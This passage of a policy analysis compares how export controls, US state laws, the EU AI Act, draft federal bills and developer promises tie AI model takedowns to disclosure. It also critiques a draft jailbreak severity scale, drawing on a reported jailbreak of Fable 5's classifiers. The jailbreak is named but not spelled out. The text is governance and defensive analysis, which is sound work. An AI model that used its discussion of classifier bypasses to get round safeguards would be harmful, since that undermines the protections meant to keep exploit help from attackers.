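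The clearinghouse deals with flaws that AI finds in other software. If Mythos 5 finds a hole in the program that a hospital uses to store X-rays, the clearinghouse can confirm it and help get a patch to every hospital with that program. The order doesn't provide for sending the clearinghouse reports of jailbreaks, such as a prompt a researcher finds that gets past Fable 5's classifiers, or for sharing those reports with OpenAI and Google. Officials could extend the clearinghouse to jailbreaks, since it would involve many of the same companies, and the process that CNAS proposed for reproducing and rating reported jailbreaks would fit well there.

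### State laws on incidents

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws requiring developers of the most capable models to report incidents, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The reports are exempt from public-records requests, and the public gets only an anonymised yearly summary, starting in 2027. New York's RAISE Act, which is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, shortens the 15-day deadline to 72 hours. Neither law creates a procedure for the state to take a model offline, so the developer decides when a withdrawn model comes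 back.

A jailbreak usually isn't an incident under these laws. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the state definitions require actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property. California's main exception is a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. Amazon's demonstration harmed nobody, so Anthropic probably would not have had to report the jailbreak in California.

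The harm requirement keeps the state office from receiving a report of every minor jailbreak. People find these all the time, and the office would struggle to spot the important reports among them. But the requirement also means that the office hears about most flaws only after they have hurt someone.

These laws also require large developers to publish safety frameworks, which describe how they test models and respond to risks. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes signs of a consensus around this approach. Outsiders can use a framework to check whether a company followed its own plan, but they still need to know that something went wrong.

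### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for AI models and for the systems that companies build with them.

The rules for models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission could start enforcing them in August 2026 under the Act's timetable. Developers of the most capable models must report serious incidents, along with possible corrective measures, to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm. As in California, a serious incident generally means harm that has already occurred, such as a death or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

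Unlike California, the Commission can request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine a developer that doesn't comply. It may first hold talks in which the developer offers its own fixes, and it can make those commitments binding. The developer has a right to know the exact grounds for a measure and normally gets at least ten working days to respond. In an emergency, the Commission can skip the wait but still has to state its grounds. Those grounds might not include the technical evidence a developer needs to repair the model, but stating them is more than the US export rules appear to require.

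The Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those used for hiring or running a power grid, link withdrawal to disclosure much more directly. If a company has reason to think its system breaks the rules, it must immediately correct, disable, withdraw or recall it, and tell the businesses that use it. If the system endangers people's health, safety or rights, the company must also investigate the cause immediately and inform the authorities.

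Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants and discovers that it gives lower scores to people with foreign names. Even if it switches the software off, the company has to tell the employers about the flaw instead of blaming maintenance, so that they can look again at the people they rejected.

A general chatbot usually isn't a high-risk system, so this rule wouldn't normally cover Fable 5. It may not cover the hiring software for a while either. The high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, to as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring.

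### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three federal bills, none of which has passed: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

#### The FRONTIER Act

The July text of the U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets a shorter reporting deadline than California's law and defines an incident more broadly. Developers would have 72 hours to report to the Commerce Department if someone got unauthorised access to a model's weights or if the developer lost control of a model, even if nobody was hurt. An ordinary jailbreak still doesn't seem to count, because the user is misusing the model through the normal service.

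Other developers would learn very little from these reports. Only officials who need a report could read it, though state attorneys general could sign up to receive copies. Congress and the president would get anonymised totals once a year, without anything that might compromise a developer's security. If a developer lost control of a model in February 2028, its competitors might not see any sign of this until the January 2029 summary.

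The July bill also included a power to suspend models, which *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post from the Canary Institute, describes:

1. The Commerce Secretary makes a written finding that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk.
2. The Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model, including the developer's internal use of it, for a provisional 45 days.
3. The developer gets a fast hearing, where the government has to prove its case.
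4. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only with a new finding.
5. The Secretary must lift the order once the risk has passed.

This is a big improvement on the June procedure. The officials would have had to put their reasons in writing and defend them, and Anthropic would probably have seen at least some of the evidence. The officials would also have had to meet a high threshold, because the bill defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

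However, the time limit wouldn't have shortened the June shutdown. Fable 5 was offline for less than three weeks, and the first order could have lasted more than six.

The Canary Institute also noticed a gap in how the Secretary would hear about a danger. Independent auditors would have to refer serious risks within 72 hours, but only the largest developers, roughly five companies, would need such auditors. The new regulator would have no power to demand documents after an incident.

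Officials might also avoid the bill's procedure. The Canary Institute reads the bill as making that procedure the only way for the federal government to restrict a frontier model because of catastrophic risk. But the June order relied partly on the risk that foreign military intelligence services would get the models. If officials could still use that justification, export controls would be the easier option because they involve no hearing or deadline.

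Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill. According to Hashim and colleagues, the new version sets no binding federal safety standards and no longer overrides stronger state laws. The Foundation for American Innovation noted that the July version would have overridden state rules on incident reporting.

#### The SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act

The SAFE AI Act would place government testers inside AI companies and let the Commerce Secretary block a model's release. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) proposes mandatory incident reports, due process, and an emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". It doesn't specify whether the developer would see the evidence behind an emergency order.

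Hashim and colleagues object to the bill's timetable. The emergency power would start almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. If incident reporting is one of the delayed measures, officials could shut down models more than a year before the law required anyone to report what had gone wrong.

The MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Requiring approval would move some disputes to before the release, but it wouldn't prevent ones like the dispute in June, because Amazon's researchers found their jailbreak despite the outside testing done before Fable 5 came out.

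A fourth bill could help other developers learn about flaws. According to the Office of Senator Adam Schiff (2026), it would let developers share information about AI security threats and coordinate their responses, with safeguards against anti-competitive behaviour. It apparently wouldn't require them to share information.

### What developers promise

No law covers jailbreaks, so most disclosure duties come from developers' own promises. Anthropic's commitments from June are among the most detailed, but they contain few deadlines. The company promised to notify the government "quickly" about significant jailbreaks, but did not specify a number of hours or days. It also promised to show officials its reports on misuse of its models before publishing them.

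In *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*, the security chief of Amazon Web Services (AWS) praised Anthropic for setting out its "SLAs", or service-level agreements, for responding to reported problems. An SLA normally contains a number, such as a reply within four hours, but Anthropic's post contains none. The closest it comes is a promise of immediate mitigations for the most severe jailbreaks. Anthropic's example of such a jailbreak is one that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banking systems.

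A researcher who reports a less severe jailbreak can't tell from this whether the repair should take a day or three months. Users and other developers have no promised date for hearing about the jailbreak either. So how quickly the company responds depends heavily on how severe it thinks the jailbreak is.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic published a draft of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale when Fable 5 returned. The scale has five levels, numbered from 0 to 4. A jailbreak at CJS-0 is only informational, and the levels above it are low, medium, high and critical. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Someone rating a jailbreak goes through these steps:

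1. **Capability gain.** How far does the jailbreak take attackers beyond the tools they already have? If the answer is nowhere, the rating stops at CJS-0. The top score is for output as good as an expert's, or output that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it.
2. **Breadth.** How many targets and kinds of attack does the technique work for? It scores zero if it works on only a single vulnerability.
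3. **Ease of weaponization.** How much work does it take to turn the technique into a real attack, once the attacker knows it?
4. **Discoverability.** How easily can an attacker get hold of the technique?
5. **Adding up.** The four scores together give a provisional level.
6. **Raising the level.** The final level can be higher than the provisional one, but never lower.

The first and third criteria are easy to confuse. Capability gain is about expertise in hacking, and ease of weaponization is about skill in handling AI models. A jailbreak might need 300 carefully worded attempts and then produce an exploit that would have taken an expert a month to write. That jailbreak would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization.

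Anthropic gives three example reasons to raise the level. The jailbreak may have produced something dangerous in itself, such as an unknown critical vulnerability in widely used software. The developer may be unable to block the jailbreak soon. Or the jailbreak may be much worse when combined with other unfixed flaws.

False alarms lower the score for capability gain. If a jailbroken model lists 50 vulnerabilities and only two are real, the attacker still needs an expert to find those two. This rule is sensible because many of the cheap models in Fort's tests reported a bug that was no longer there.

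#### The Log4Shell example

Anthropic illustrates the first criterion with Log4Shell, a vulnerability that became public in December 2021. It was in Log4j, a free tool that a huge number of programs use to record what they do. An attacker could take over a server by getting it to record a certain line of text.

A jailbreak that makes a model find Log4Shell would have received a serious rating in December 2021, assuming no other tool could find it, because it would have given attackers a way into a large part of the internet. Today every vulnerability scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak adds nothing and drops to CJS-0, even though the model behaves the same way and nobody has repaired its safeguards.

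This way of scoring suits takedown decisions, because taking a model offline helps little if attackers can do the same thing elsewhere. It also means that ratings go out of date, so officials who justify a takedown with a high rating should check it again when a competitor releases a stronger model.

Anthropic uses a similar moving standard for Fable 5's classifiers, which should block searches for vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find, but mostly allow searches for those they can find. Fable 5 should therefore refuse fewer requests as other models improve.

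One badly protected model can lower the ratings of jailbreaks in every other model. Suppose a company releases an open-weight model in January that writes a certain kind of exploit for anyone who asks. A jailbreak that makes Fable 5 write the same kind of exploit then gives attackers nothing new, so it scores zero. That is a good reason not to take Fable 5 offline, but the rating has fallen even though the open-weight model has made the world more dangerous.

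The July text of the FRONTIER Act doesn't count information as part of a catastrophic risk if the public can already get it elsewhere, unless the other source is another general-purpose AI model. Anthropic argued that other models could do the same things as the jailbroken Fable 5. That argument lowers the severity on Anthropic's own scale, but it wouldn't satisfy the bill's exception.

If Anthropic was right about what the jailbreak added, Amazon's finding would have been rated CJS-0 in the scale's first step. If the administration officials were right that the jailbreak opened up the model's full abilities, that first score would have been high. The two sides couldn't have settled that argument with the scale on June 12, but they would have known what they needed to test.

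#### How secrecy lowers the score

Keeping a technique secret can lower the rating of an unrepaired flaw, because a confidential technique can score zero for discoverability while a public one gets the full score.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that each criterion is scored from 0 to 4 and that a jailbreak needs 10 points to be rated high. A jailbreak that scores 3 on each of the first three criteria has 9 points. If the reporter keeps it confidential, the total stays at 9 and the rating is medium, but if somebody posts it on a forum, the total rises to 13 and the rating becomes high, even though the flaw in the model is the same.

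The best defence of rating widely known jailbreaks higher is that the scale measures urgency. Suppose a developer learns of two equally powerful jailbreaks at the same time. Thousands of people are sharing one online, and only three researchers know the other. The developer should fix the public one first, so a scale that rated them equally would be less useful. The rule also rewards researchers who report privately, because keeping a jailbreak quiet makes a government less likely to demand a takedown while the developer fixes it.

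Keeping a flaw secret works as a defence as long as nobody else learns of it and it gets repaired. A low severity rating can delay the repair, which gives other people more time to find the flaw. A few maintainers knew about a PHP flaw for two years, which shows how long a flaw can stay secret when there is no deadline.

The draft's scoring rules also conflict when a jailbreak is both easy to find and secret. A jailbreak gets the full score if it is "so easy to find that it might as well be public", but zero if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. Amazon's "fix this code" arguably met both conditions before the news came out, and the draft doesn't explain which rule takes precedence. The first should, because an attacker who can guess the prompt doesn't need a leak.

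CVSS, the standard scoring system for ordinary software flaws, handles this better by giving each flaw a base score that doesn't depend on who knows about it, then adjusting separately for attackers' activity. A jailbreak scale could do the same. The base score would set the deadline for the repair, and the adjusted score would help decide whether to limit access in the meantime.

#### Who drafted the scale

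Anthropic and its partners in drafting the scale, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, know a lot about jailbreaks, but they all sell access to AI models and benefit if flaws in their own models get low ratings. The draft doesn't specify who decides whether to raise a level. The rule against lowering a level is a useful protection, but a developer can still reach a low level by giving itself low scores in the first four steps.

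Critics have accused Anthropic of going easy on itself elsewhere. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that a bill the company had circulated among lawmakers was weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. That doesn't make the severity scale wrong, and Anthropic published the draft and asked for criticism. But someone other than the developer should do the scoring when the result could keep a model online.

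### Which rules connect a takedown to disclosure

The table compares the main rules and promises, including the July version of the FRONTIER Act, which isn't law.

| Rule | Who can order a withdrawal | Who must be told, and how soon | Who decides on the return |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export controls | Commerce Department | The company learns that it needs a licence, with no apparent right to the evidence | Commerce Department |
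| Executive order of June 2 | Nobody | Nobody | Not covered |
| California's SB 53 | Nobody | State office within 15 days of an incident, or an authority within 24 hours if lives are at risk | Developer |
| New York's RAISE Act | Nobody | State office within 72 hours of an incident | Developer |
| EU AI Act, most capable models | European Commission | AI Office without undue delay after an incident; the developer learns the grounds for a withdrawal | Commission, if it required the withdrawal |
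| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Developer or national authority | Business users immediately, and authorities if the system endangers people | Developer, or the authority if it ordered the withdrawal |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Commerce Secretary | Commerce Department within 72 hours of an incident; the developer gets a hearing | Commerce Secretary, who must lift the order once the risk passes |
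| Anthropic's commitments | Anthropic | US government "quickly" after a significant jailbreak | Anthropic |

The EU's rule for high-risk systems links withdrawal to disclosure most strongly, because the company's duty to explain starts when it corrects or withdraws the system. American carmakers already follow a similar rule. When Waymo recalled its cars over closed freeway lanes, it had to file a public report describing the defect. The FRONTIER Act's suspension power also links withdrawal to disclosure, though mainly between the government and the developer.

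Export controls allow a takedown with very little disclosure, while the state laws require disclosure after some incidents but have no procedure for a takedown. If a developer finds a dangerous jailbreak before anyone gets hurt, it probably doesn't have to report anything in California or New York, whether it quietly takes the model offline or leaves it online and does nothing.

None of these rules clearly requires anyone to warn other developers about a jailbreak that might also work on their models. The FRONTIER Act would even keep the details of incident reports from those developers. A government office that already receives such reports could privately share the technique with the affected companies' security teams, without waiting for the yearly summary.
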